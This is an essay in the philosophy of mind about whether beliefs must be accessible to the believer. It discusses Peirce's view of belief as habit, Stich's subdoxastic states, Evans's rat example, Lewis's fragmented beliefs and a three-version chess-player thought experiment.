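# Must a belief be accessible? Cognitive habits and the accessibility condition on belief

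## Belief, habit and the question of access

A belief is the state of taking something to be true, such as that it is raining or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. What the believer takes to be true is the belief's content. Philosophers and psychologists use the notion of belief mostly to explain what people do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. The encyclopedia's entry on belief treats this link with action as what all kinds of belief have in common. Many philosophers also accept the accessibility condition, which says that a state is a belief only if it is in some way accessible to the person who has it. The weakest version, minimal accessibility, requires only that the believer can use the content as a basis for judgment and action.

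The accessibility condition raises a problem for an old and still attractive theory that beliefs are habits of mind, though it seems harmless for beliefs about beer. People are unaware of most of their habits, and there may be some they could never become aware of. If such habits exist, either some beliefs are inaccessible to the people who hold them, or some habits of mind are not beliefs and we need a way to tell which ones.

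Belief, in the sense used here, is a lasting state. Someone who believes that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey still believes it when she is asleep or thinking about something else. A judgment is the event of taking something to be so at a particular moment. A man who looks out at a wet street judges in a second that it has rained, and may go on believing it all day. In a related distinction, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind and standing the rest of the time. It also describes tacit beliefs, which people have never put into thought or words but would agree with at once. Its example is the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States, which few readers will have considered before.

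A belief that nobody is thinking of is usually taken to be a disposition, a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions, which is present even when it is not showing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed this idea in drafts from 1872 and 1873, which survive as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*. He wrote that a diamond's hardness consists only in the fact that nothing will scratch it, yet nobody supposes that it becomes hard when another stone first rubs against it. An inkstand is heavy all day, although its heaviness consists only in the fact that it will fall if its support is removed. Peirce then applied the point to minds. Knowing French means that the French words come when the occasion arises, and it would be silly to say that a speaker knows only the word she is using now. Likewise, Peirce said he had always believed that prussic acid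 is a poison, without always having the acid on his mind. His belief consisted in the fact that if he thought of drinking it, he would think of poison, and of whatever else that thought brings with it, including a refusal to drink.

Peirce was less consistent about this than the drafts suggest. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it, and he concluded that calling it soft would not be false, only an unusual way of talking. If the same went for minds, then whether a person had a belief they never had occasion to use would depend only on how we chose to talk. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what a person believes, even on subjects that never come up, has to accept the view in the drafts instead.

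### Peirce's two descriptions of belief

The idea that belief is a kind of readiness was fairly new at the time. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces it to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, who tied belief to the will and defined it as that upon which a man is prepared to act. David Hume had treated belief as a special vividness of an idea, and other writers were still describing it as a mental assent or an emotion of conviction while Peirce and his friends were discussing Bain in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The question of access arises when belief is treated as a habit. It does not arise on the older view, which H. H. Price describes in his Gifford lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*. On that view, to believe is to perform the mental act of assenting to a proposition one is already entertaining, and one can hardly do that without having the proposition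 in mind.

Peirce made two statements about belief that seem to conflict. In 1878 he wrote that belief "is something that we are aware of", that it appeases the irritation of doubt, and that it sets up in our nature a rule of action, or habit. In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) said that belief is a habit of mind that endures for some time and is "mostly (at least) unconscious", not a momentary mode of consciousness.

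The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is to look at what the earlier one describes, which is a train of thought from hesitation to decision. Peirce is in a horse-car, finds a nickel and five coppers in his purse, and has to decide how to pay the fare. Belief is the point where his thinking comes to rest, which he compares to the half-close at the end of a musical phrase. A person can be well aware of that moment and still be unaware, a week later, of the habit it left behind. On this reading, Peirce's 1878 claim about awareness applies to the arrival of a belief, which is really a judgment, and his 1905 claim about unconsciousness applies to the state that follows.

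Peirce's drafts of 1873 already describe belief both as something we feel and as something that is never present to the mind, so the view that he began with conscious beliefs and ended with unconscious ones is only partly right. In one fragment, he says that doubt and belief feel different, as red differs from blue, and that we can almost always tell without any experiment which of the two we are in. In another, he says that a belief cannot be present to the mind during any stretch of time. It consists in ideas succeeding one another according to a general rule, and neither the thought of the rule nor the passing ideas amount to that. A thought can be a sign of a belief, he says, but is never the belief itself.

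Chevalier (2015), in *The role of emotional interpretants in Peirce's theory of belief and doubt*, does find a change, but it concerns the role of feeling. In the 1870s Peirce held that a feeling of discomfort starts an inquiry and a feeling of comfort ends it. By 1905 he held that a feeling of uneasiness is a sign of doubt, but that doubt does not consist in the feeling. If it did, Chevalier argues, introspection would give us our doubts and beliefs directly, and pragmatism would have nothing left to clarify. Presumably the same holds for belief, so someone can have a belief without the feeling that marks it.

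The 1878 essay supports the same reading. Peirce says there that the essence of belief is the establishment of a habit. Two beliefs that settle the same doubt by producing the same rule of action are one belief, he says, however differently they strike consciousness, just as a tune stays the same tune in another key. So although he lists awareness among the properties of belief, it makes no difference to which belief a person has. That would be odd if awareness were a defining feature, which suggests that he listed it as something that usually accompanies belief.

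In his drafts, Peirce does give awareness a role, which is to open beliefs to correction. He imagined a mind that reasons without ever knowing that it reasons. Its conclusions come from its premises, and there is a right and a wrong way for it to think, but it has no notion of the difference and cannot criticise anything it does. A mind that can criticise its beliefs needs "a sensation of believing" to show it which ideas it is connecting. This awareness does not turn habits into beliefs, and the uncritical mind seems to have beliefs already.

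### What the habit theorist owes

The difficulty comes from three claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. Beliefs are habits of mind.
2. Some habits of mind are closed for good to the person who has them.
3. A belief is always accessible to the person who has it.

The three claims are consistent, although they look inconsistent. "Beliefs are habits" does not entail that all cognitive habits (settled tendencies to think, infer or expect in a certain way in certain circumstances) are beliefs, any more than "oaks are trees" entails that all trees are oaks. Someone can hold all three by denying that the closed habits are beliefs.

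If a belief is nothing over and above a habit, and only some cognitive habits are beliefs, she must explain what distinguishes those habits from the rest. In 1873 Peirce came close to drawing no such distinction. He wrote that if every habitual connection of ideas can affect the will, which he thought probable, then "a belief and an habitual connection of ideas are one and the same." That would make a great many habits beliefs. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he compared belief to a habit of the nervous system, the one that makes the mouth water at the smell of a peach. The analogy is reasonably good for a state that has no effect until the right occasion, but salivating at the smell of a peach doesn't amount to having a belief about peaches.

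In a passage from 1902 that Engel quotes, Peirce says that a general belief differs from other habits in being active in the imagination. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first will probably not think definitely of the left leg going first when he imagines getting dressed. But a man who believes that fire is dangerous, and who imagines a fire bursting out beside him, will also imagine himself jumping back. Imagination can also shape habits, which Peirce thought the most important point. Someone who works out in imagination what he ought to do in a fire forms a habit that will affect what he does in a real one. Two years later Peirce gave a different formula, that to believe a proposition is to have a "controlled and contented habit" of acting, one that brings the desired results only if the proposition is true. The trouser habit fails this test as well, since getting the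 trousers on does not depend on the truth of any proposition about legs.

The test of imagination is already a kind of accessibility condition, since it checks whether a habit shows up when its owner imagines a situation. So the accessibility condition may be a missing part of the habit theory, though it first looked like an outside objection. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, similarly used access to consciousness, along with a readiness to combine with other beliefs in inference, to distinguish beliefs from the non-belief states that help cause them. Others would draw this distinction differently. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that cases where people's words and actions conflict force us to choose whether a state's tie to speech and conscious judgment makes it a belief, or its tie to action does. Intellectualists choose speech and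 conscious judgment.

Whether a habit that its owner cannot notice counts as a belief depends largely on what role beliefs are meant to play. In his 1905 essay, Peirce treats thinking as a kind of conduct that is largely subject to self-control. A person reflects on what she has done, feels some self-reproach or none, and so prepares herself for the next occasion. Peirce adds that we never blame anybody for what had been beyond his power of previous self-control. A person cannot reflect in this way on a habit she cannot notice, so such a habit is a poor candidate for belief if beliefs are the states that people answer for, though it may be an excellent one if they are the states that explain conduct.

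### What is accessed, how, and how firmly

The accessibility condition has to concern what could come to mind or be put to use, not what a person is currently aware of. Requiring current awareness would rule out the beliefs about prussic acid and Trenton, and every belief of a sleeping person. Peirce asked whether it is a new man who wakes every morning. The word "accessible" covers several things here, which are best considered separately.

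| Question | Possible answers | The belief that prussic acid is a poison |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person have access to? | The content; the fact that she believes it; the habit at work | That the acid is a poison; that she thinks so; her tendency to put the glass down |
| By what route? | Use in reasoning and action; report; introspection; inference from her own behaviour; conscious experience | She locks the bottle away; she warns a guest; she asks herself and finds no doubt; she notices that she always moves the bottle; the thought "poison" crosses her mind |
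| How firmly? | Now; when asked; once a block is gone; in principle | She is thinking of it; she would say so at once; she would say so once her panic passed; she could work it out with enough help |

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A small child can use the content "the stove is hot" all day without having the idea of a belief, so she has access to the content but not to the fact that she believes it. A man who notices that he crosses the road whenever he sees a certain dog may conclude that he believes the dog is dangerous, in which case he learns of his belief by observing his own behavior. An exam candidate who cannot recall a date until she has left the room had the content all along, but something blocked her access to it.

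"Use in reasoning and action" includes reasoning that leads to no action. In another Gifford lecture, *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price considers the view that to believe something is to act as if it were true, and objects that this gives belief a role only in practical reasoning. People use their beliefs as premises in inferences of all kinds. Someone who believes that the acid is a poison will also draw conclusions about how a character in a novel died, and these need not affect what she does.

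Versions of the accessibility condition differ in whether they require access to a belief's content or to the fact that one has the belief. Minimal accessibility requires only that the believer can use the content. Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, require a form of conscious accessibility: a state is a belief only if its owner has a disposition to access its content in a corresponding conscious judgment. Introspective access means knowing that one has the belief without inferring this from one's own behaviour. An argument for one of these requirements is not by itself an argument for another. The child at the stove meets the minimal requirement, may well meet the conscious one, and does not need introspective access.

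A theory of belief can also give consciousness a role without making conscious access a requirement. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a set of dispositions, some to act in certain ways and others to have certain experiences. On this view, an experience such as a flash of surprise at finding the bottle on the dinner table can manifest a belief, as an action can.

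In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious". A state is access conscious when its content is poised for free use in reasoning and for the direct rational control of action and speech. It is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Block thought that each could occur without the other, at least conceivably. His example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been pounding outside for a while. On Block's description, she was hearing the drill all along, but the noise became available to her for thought and speech only at noon. For access without experience, he imagined a patient who sees nothing in part of his visual field because of brain damage, but who learns to guess what is there without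 any prompting, until the answers simply come to him.

A belief that nobody is thinking of is not conscious in either sense, at least on any ordinary reading of Block. Unlike the drill at eleven o'clock, the belief about Trenton has no experience to go with it. So an accessible belief need not be access conscious. Its content only has to be able to get into the position Block describes, which makes accessibility a disposition too. Whether the content must also be able to appear in an experience is a further question, and Overgaard and Salice's argument concerns phenomenal consciousness.

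Privileged access is the special way in which a person is supposed to know her own beliefs and nobody else's. D. H. Mellor's account in *Conscious Belief* (1978) supplies a reason for keeping it out of the definition of "belief". Mellor took a conscious belief to involve a second belief, the belief that one has the first. If every belief required a second belief of this kind, the second would need a third, the third a fourth, and nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things about herself.

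A defender can weaken the definition to require only that the owner *could* come to believe that she has the belief. She would then need ever more capacities, but not ever more beliefs, which is less alarming. Even so, suppose that some state leads a woman to act and reason exactly as a belief would, but she has no special way of knowing about it. The definition would rule out the state as a belief without any investigation. People do usually seem to know what they believe, but making this true by definition would hide an interesting fact that needs explaining.

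One objection to Mellor's account of conscious belief, included in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, is that second-order belief is too broad to capture its particular character. The objection is understandable, since a person can acquire a belief about her own beliefs from any source, including other people.

### The chess player

Suppose a chess player has for years, over thousands of games, kept her knights rather than her bishops whenever she had the choice. Textbooks mostly rate the two pieces about equal, often with a slight edge for the bishop, so the preference is her own. The example has three versions.

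In version A, the chess player says, if asked, that knights are worth more. In version B, she would not say this, and she learns of the habit only from the records of her games. In version C, a preference for knights is only a rough description of a more detailed pattern. How much she will give up to save a knight depends on the pawns, the clock, the opponent's last few moves and many other things. A program can predict her choices, but its rule is many pages long, and the pattern is too complex for her ever to grasp.

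Version A is the easy case, but it is a clear case of an accessible belief only if her answer comes from the same state that moves her hand. She can report the content when asked, and she could presumably use it to advise a beginner. She may have no access to the habit, though, and might be surprised to hear that she had never once broken it. Her answer and her habit may also be unrelated, since she might have picked up the remark about knights from a book last week and the habit from a teacher at the age of nine.

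By Peirce's own rule, A and B do not have quite the same habit. He held that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead someone to act in any circumstances that could possibly occur, however improbable. The two women follow the same rule of action at the board, so they can seem to have the same belief by the standard of the 1878 essay, which does not count a mere difference in consciousness. But they do different things when asked to teach a class of beginners, so their difference in access is also a difference in practice. A habit theorist can therefore take access seriously without adding a special conscious feeling to the habit.

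Version C can fail to be a belief for either of two reasons. The first is that she has no access to the pattern. She can learn that it exists, call it Rule 17 and trust the program that found it, but she then knows only that she has some habit or other. The second is that the pattern may have no content to access, nothing that could sensibly follow the words "she believes that". Peirce's criterion doesn't help here, because what the habit would lead her to do is definite, even though it would take many pages to describe. If C is not a belief because it lacks content, the accessibility condition is not what rules it out.

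In the remaining version, B, Peirce's two marks of belief may well conflict. Keeping the knights serves her purposes only if knights are in fact worth more, which fits part of the 1904 formula, though the word "controlled" hardly fits before she finds out. But when she imagines an exchange, she may not picture herself saving the knight, just as the man in the trousers does not picture his left leg. The case as described does not settle this.

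Then she goes through the records, counts, and concludes that she always keeps her knights. Any spectator has the same evidence, and a regular opponent may have known for years. The belief she has gained is about herself, and its truth depends on her games. She has not yet taken any view on whether knights are worth more, which depends on the pieces. She can accept what the records show, attribute the habit to her teacher, and resolve to break it. Even if she concludes, "Evidently I believe that knights are worth more," she is still describing herself. She then has the second-order belief that Mellor's account requires, but no conscious belief that knights are worth more, as the objection in the handout would lead one to expect.

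Peirce's 1895 definition of judgment blurs this distinction. Times and Seasons' *Pragmatism as Mormon Epistemology Part 2* (2017) quotes him as calling judgment an "act of consciousness in which a person thinks he recognizes a belief". The definition fits the man who asks himself about prussic acid and finds that he has no doubt. The chess player may also think that she recognises a belief, but she does so by counting, and she comes to take something to be so about herself, whereas the man takes something to be so about the acid.

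Her discovery may well lead her to a judgment about knights. She might wonder whether she was right all those years, play through a few dozen endings, and decide that the knight is the better piece in the closed positions she likes. But she would be basing that judgment on the endings. She might have drawn the opposite conclusion from them and still kept the knight the next evening, with the clock running.

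## The argument that a belief must be usable in judgment and action

The chess player has kept her knights for years, so something in her must explain this habit. It may be a belief that knights are worth more, or it may be what Stich called a subdoxastic (roughly, "below belief") state. He distinguished such states from beliefs partly because people can use their beliefs for almost anything.

Stich comes to the distinction through an old problem about reasons. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but they cannot infer all of them, or their reasons would run in a circle or go back forever. On one common account, a person who sees a pig a few metres away comes to believe, without inference, that there is a pig nearby. Her belief still has causes in her eyes and brain, and some of those causes carry information. Stich describes three cases of this kind.

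One of Stich's cases concerns grammar. People who are given a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can sort new sentences with impressive consistency, even if they have never studied grammar, but they cannot say how they do it. Stich supposes that some mechanism draws on stored information about their language. He treats this information as a set of rules for the sake of argument, though he suspects that it takes some other form.

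He takes another case from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or towards the ears. Since the dots were random, the only clue to depth was the small difference between the images in the two eyes, called binocular disparity. People said that some dots looked nearer but could not say why, although their visual systems had presumably registered the disparity.

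In the remaining case, Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the girl in the retouched photograph more attractive. They could not explain why, and generally could not say how the pictures differed. Some state in each man presumably recorded that one pair of pupils was larger.

Stich thinks it intuitively obvious that the stored rules and the record of disparity are not beliefs. He has the same intuition, though weaker, about the record of the pupils. Intuitions like these are not much of an argument, and Stich grants that a distinction in everyday thinking may not interest psychologists. So he looks for the features people respond to when they draw it.

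### What the stored rules lack

One feature is access. When someone asks a normal adult about something she believes, she will generally say it is so, provided she is paying attention and does not want to deceive. She can usually also say that she believes it. Stich distinguishes these abilities because toddlers often have only the first. Both abilities go with a conscious experience of having the thought. Someone who is temporarily paralysed or intends to lie will still generally have this experience when the subject is raised.

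Nobody has this kind of access to the stored rules of grammar. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much less work if people were aware of these rules.

Psychoanalysts, however, speak of unconscious beliefs. Stich has qualms about psychoanalysis but allows for such beliefs. He claims that beliefs are accessible under normal conditions and when no psychological mechanism is blocking their ordinary route to awareness, so a repressed belief can still be a belief. He would even reconsider whether the stored rules of grammar are beliefs if someone found a mechanism actively keeping them out of awareness. He is much more reluctant to accept a special category of beliefs that by their nature cannot become conscious.

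This clause makes the access requirement harder to apply. Skidelsky (2007) reports in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* that the philosopher Martin Davies pointed out that the clause may count as beliefs the very states Stich wanted to exclude, since anyone can suppose that something is blocking access to them. A defender of the clause needs some evidence for the block besides the lack of access it is supposed to explain.

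Hess's photographs raise a different difficulty. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Similarly, a woman who has not thought of her mother's maiden name all week can give it when asked, and she believed all week that it was her mother's name. One could therefore say that the men believed all along that the pupils were larger. Stich suggests that the question about the name brings up an old belief, whereas the question about the pupils makes the men form a new one. But he needs a reason to describe the cases differently, and access does not provide one, because in both cases the answer comes when someone asks.

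He explains this by inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. A man who believes that the pupils are larger in one photograph, and then notices that the earlobes are larger too, may well conclude that several features of the face are larger. One of Hess's subjects who notices the earlobes is unlikely to draw this conclusion unless he first becomes aware of the difference in pupil size.

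The record of disparity is more isolated still. Suppose someone's visual system records that a dot lies five seconds of arc nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot on the right. This record can lead to beliefs about which dots look nearer, and to very little else. Probably none of the person's beliefs could produce the record, either. A vision scientist might come to *believe* the same thing about the dot from a colleague or an instrument, and she could then use that belief in an argument about anything from eye disease to the quality of the instrument.

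Stich's best-known example is also about grammar. A woman's language system stores a certain rule, *r*. She has read some linguistics and believes that if *r* is true, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she believed *r*, even wrongly, she would be likely to conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But the stored rule does not lead her to draw that conclusion, although she relies on it whenever she speaks. People can also fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs through haste or lack of interest, but however hard she thinks about Chomsky, she will never be able to use the stored rule as a premise.

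In the example, the woman is both unaware of *r* and unable to reason from it, and either fact might be why we hesitate to say that she believes it. Declan Smithies has since varied the example to separate these facts. Stich had no need to, because he thought that we can be aware of our beliefs and reason from them, but can do neither with subdoxastic states. He suspected that it is no accident that the two abilities occur together, but admitted that he was not conscious of any premises from which he might have inferred this.

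### The rat and the poison

In *Reply*, Gareth Evans (1981) came to a similar view by asking what people can do with a belief. He was discussing whether speakers know the rules that give their sentences meaning, and he compared these rules to a rat's aversion to a food that once made it ill. Someone might be inclined to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, gives a fuller account of why Evans thought we should resist. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, as the rat does. But she may also keep her family away from it, or make sure that they get some. She may swallow a little every day to build up a resistance, or take just enough to get out of an obligation. What she does depends on what she wants and on what else she believes. The rat only stays away from the food. Evans's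 argument, as Wright reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. What a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs and her desires, so a single belief can serve indefinitely many projects.
2. A belief can also combine with other beliefs to produce new ones.
3. The rat's state leads only to its avoiding the food.
4. So the rat's state is not a belief.
5. A speaker's stored rules of meaning lead only to her speaking and understanding her language, and they do not combine with her other beliefs to produce new ones.
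6. So the stored rules are not beliefs either.

The argument works only if premises 1 and 2 describe what a state must be like to be a belief, and someone who thinks that the rat has a belief will deny that they do. Wright replies that calling the rat's state a belief explains nothing more than saying that the food made the rat ill and that the rat now avoids it. Calling a person's state a belief does explain more, because it helps us predict what she will do when her aims change. Wright imagines a rat that might change our minds because it carries the food to an aggressor's feeding place, keeps its young away from the food, and puts some in an experimenter's tea.

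This reply is weaker than it looks, because a description that adds nothing may still be true, and someone could therefore insist that the rat has a belief. But a habit theorist doesn't need a proof. She needs a difference between beliefs and other habits, and Evans offers one that we can test by changing what a person wants, leaving the habit alone, and seeing whether her behaviour changes to suit the new aim. Peirce's account of habit has room for this test, since he identified a habit by how it might lead someone to act in any possible circumstances, which include what the person wants. The argument only needs a creature as inflexible as Evans's rat, and whether real rats are that inflexible is a matter for experimental psychologists.

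John Campbell objected that some genuine knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, serves very few projects. Wright answers that what matters is whether a person's behaviour would vary if her other beliefs and desires did, not how many projects she actually uses the knowledge for. Depending on what else she believes and wants, someone who knows the plot can tell it to a friend, invent a false ending to mislead a rival who has an exam in the morning, or keep quiet.

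The stored rules of meaning seem quite different to Evans. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes his claim that such a state is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". Wright makes this more plausible by contrasting a rule for a single word with knowledge of what a whole sentence means. A speaker who knows what a sentence means can use this knowledge to lie, to agree or to say nothing. The rule for a word seems only to produce beliefs about the meanings of sentences that contain it, and Wright cannot think of any desire that would lead the speaker to use it for something else.

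Waights Hickman disputes premise 5 in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*. She argues that speakers do have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic facts and principles, and that their competence consists in it. If she is right, Evans chose a bad example. But she defends the speakers' knowledge by arguing that it is accessible, so her view does not count against premises 1 and 2.

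Evans still allowed that the stored rules could be real. He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might have a separate state for each sentence or for each word, and either way she would understand the same hundred sentences. Researchers could use other evidence to tell which she has. If she has a state for each word, she can understand a new sentence made from words she has already met, and if injury or illness destroys one of these states, she tends to lose all ten sentences that contain the word. Evans called such states "tacit knowledge", which is confusing because they are nothing like the tacit belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president. The blog post denies that they are knowledge of any kind. A state like this can be real, explain much of what a person does and leave evidence for researchers to find without being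 one of her beliefs. The same could be true of a chess player's habits.

### Harman's alternative

On Stich's reading of *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman rejected the distinction between beliefs and the states that help to cause them. People judge how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. Psychologists describe this as information processing, and Harman finds it natural to call it inference, just as we say that a computer infers something. The premises cannot be beliefs about how things look, because some of the inference happens before things look any way to the perceiver. So Harman traces the premises to the stimulation of the retina. He argues that the perceiver uses these stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", and that this is some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

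If Harman is right, the record of disparity and the record of the pupils are both beliefs. A belief would then not need to be available for anything beyond the one process that uses it, and minimal accessibility would be false.

Stich agrees that the processes behind perception may well turn out to be inference, if research shows that they are enough like ordinary inference. But he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. The disagreement is about more than words, even if Harman seems to stretch "belief" and Stich "inference". If we called all the states involved in these processes beliefs, the ones we already call beliefs would still differ from the rest, and we would need a new word for them.

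Stich also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe when light strikes his retina. The belief can hardly be that his retina is being stimulated, since most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman replies that the stimulations are the data, not something the data are about, and that it may be impossible to put their content into words. Stich takes this as a concession, because Harman has now found a difference between these states and ordinary beliefs. Stich sees no special difficulty in saying what a subdoxastic state represents, only in adding that the perceiver believes it.

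Harman can fairly reply that his principle is simple, whereas Stich relies on a difference between having many inferential connections and having few. A defender of Stich's view would like to find something more definite that underlies this difference.

### Davies on concepts

According to Skidelsky, Davies argued in 1989 that access and integration both depend on the content of beliefs consisting of concepts that the believer has. Nobody can believe that water is odourless without the concepts of water and of being odourless. Davies took from Evans the view that having a concept is a general ability. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the window is open can also think that the window is hot. Evans called this the generality constraint.

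A person's visual system can record disparity even if she has no concept of it. A vision scientist has the concept but does not use it in seeing depth. Such records also do not combine with thoughts as thoughts combine with each other. A man who can think that Chomsky is tired, and whose visual system records that a dot is displaced, may be unable to think that Chomsky is displaced in that sense. His visual system may hold no information about Chomsky at all. If Davies is right, beliefs are so widely usable because they have reusable parts, and a belief can bear on any other thought that shares some of them.

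Skidelsky doubts that any of the three features, access, integration or concepts, distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states in a principled way. She objects to Davies's feature, concepts, by appealing to perceptual experience. Many philosophers, including Davies, hold that experience has content that does not consist of concepts. A person can see a precise shade of green, for instance, without having a concept of that shade. If a lack of concepts marked a state as subdoxastic, then seeing the green would be subdoxastic, like the stored rules of grammar, and hardly anyone thinks that it is.

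Skidelsky challenges the argument from integration by drawing on the philosopher Mark Richard, who noted that ordinary beliefs can also fail to combine. A woman believes that if Twain is asleep, there will be trouble. She also believes that Clemens is asleep. Twain and Clemens are the same man, but she does not conclude that there will be trouble. Richard suggests that subdoxastic states may fail to combine with beliefs for a similar reason. They probably represent things in a different form, so their contents do not match those of beliefs. If so, the woman in Stich's example may fail to draw the conclusion about Chomsky because of this mismatch, and her failure does not show that the stored rule is not a belief.

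The two cases are only partly alike. Once the woman in Richard's example learns that Twain is Clemens, she uses her old belief about Clemens to draw the conclusion. If a linguist tells the woman in Stich's example that *r* is a rule of her language, she also draws the conclusion, but she does so without using the stored rule, since she relies on what the linguist said and would have done so even if the linguist had been wrong.

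Richard also imagines someone with a mechanism in her head that makes her believe that Finland has invaded Canada whenever she registers a sentence with a certain structure. We could describe her as reasoning by a general rule from a stored conditional and a record of the structure, which would suggest that subdoxastic states can also take part in general reasoning. But the mechanism adds only one connection. If there were thousands more, so that the record could help her with whatever she was doing, calling it a belief would no longer seem odd, as Stich's view would lead us to expect.

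Skidelsky prefers to distinguish states of the whole person, such as seeing a chair, from states of the person's subsystems, such as an early record of light intensities. She thinks a state belongs to the person partly because it figures in explanations that make sense of what the person does as a rational agent. That seems reasonable, but it leads back towards Evans's view, because a state that makes sense of what someone does in light of her aims contributes differently when her aims are different.

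These doubts do little to weaken minimal accessibility, because they concern where to draw the complete boundary between beliefs and other states. Minimal accessibility gives only a necessary condition, so a usable state may still fail to be a belief for some other reason. A counterexample would have to be a belief that its owner could not use.

### Beliefs that do not combine

Integration comes in degrees, so it is hard to say when a belief is usable enough. Even the stored rules of grammar have some connection with beliefs, since they help to produce beliefs about what other people have said. Stich himself describes subdoxastic states as only "largely" isolated. According to Malmgren in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, the standard view assumes that there is a salient threshold somewhere, with subdoxastic states below it.

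The states that Stich and Evans discuss are so far apart that we don't need to know where the threshold is. But a baker's feel for when dough is ready might be in between. He uses it for bread and for pizza, and to decide whether to turn the oven on, but perhaps he could never use it to judge someone else's written recipe. There may be no definite answer to whether he has a belief about dough or only a skill with it. A habit theorist should not mind this much, because habits also vary in how general they are. If beliefs are habits, she would expect some unclear cases.

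Compartmentalised beliefs are a more serious problem. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example of his own in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. His beliefs about the directions of the street and the railway were ordinary ones, but they belonged to different fragments, so he did not make even the simple inference that the two were not parallel.

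So minimal accessibility should not require that a belief combine with *all* the others whenever it is relevant. Lewis's beliefs pass a weaker test. He could presumably have used his belief about the street to direct a visitor, sketch a map or work out which side would be in the shade. His beliefs could also combine, although at first nothing had brought them together. When he did bring the fragments together, he at once came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

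People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a spouse. This belief tends to have little effect on their other beliefs, even when the people around them try to get them to connect it with those beliefs. Smithies takes this to show that a conscious belief can be inferentially isolated. Malmgren replies that the patients very probably have an impairment that interferes with the belief's normal effects. She argues that a state can be integrated even when something prevents it from having the effects it otherwise would.

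This applies Stich's clause about blocking to inference instead of awareness, and it can be abused in the same way. Someone could say that the stored rules of grammar are fully integrated beliefs whose connections are all blocked. To assess such a claim, we can ask what would have to change for the state to become usable. Lewis needed only a moment's thought about a map. In the Capgras patient, there is independent evidence of an impairment, and we can tell from other people's beliefs about their spouses what the patient's belief would do without it. But a speaker who cannot reason from her stored grammar does not seem to be impaired. To make the rules available to her, we would apparently have to add connections that healthy speakers never had rather than remove an obstacle.

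### The chess player tries to lose

In version A, the chess player says that knights are worth more, and we can suppose that her answer and her play come from the same state. She can use this state to decide which endings to study, to bet on a stranger's game, or to conclude that a textbook is wrong. Her state is usable in the way Evans and Stich require.

In version C, where the pattern is too complex for her to grasp, the state behind her choices resembles the stored rules of grammar. She looks at a possible exchange and thinks, "No, not that one." She can use this judgment, for instance by putting it in her notes or warning her partner in a team game. But she cannot reason from the many-page rule that helped to produce it. Davies's feature is less useful here than one might expect, because she has the concepts of a pawn and a clock, and perhaps all the others in the rule. She cannot hold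 a thought that long. She could use a belief *about* Rule 17 in many ways, such as to sell the program to an opponent, but she would have got that belief from the program, not from the habit.

Under Version B, whether the chess player has a belief depends on whether her habit adapts to her purpose, which the case left open. She keeps her knights, but she would not say that they are worth more. Suppose that she plays her young nephew and wants him to win without noticing that she is helping. If she still keeps her knights, her habit is like the rat's and not a belief, because it does one thing whether or not it suits her purpose.

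But suppose that she gives the knights away first. When she sets up a handicap game, she takes a knight off the stronger player's side. When she watches other people play, she tends to back the one who has kept the knights. Her preference now shows itself in ways that depend on her aims, much like the belief about the poison. It also affects her judgments, because she will look at a position and think that White is winning without being able to say why. She still does not know that she values knights more highly, and the thought that they are worth more has never occurred to her.

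Someone might object that teaching is a project too. If she wants to tell a beginner the truth about the pieces, a usable belief ought to help her, and in version B it does not. As in the Chomsky case, she may also believe that if knights are worth more, then her favourite textbook is wrong, and yet go on trusting the textbook. These are real gaps in what she can do with the state, and if there were enough of them, it would be more like a collection of separate skills than a belief. But a few gaps do not settle whether it is a belief, since Lewis's beliefs had gaps too.

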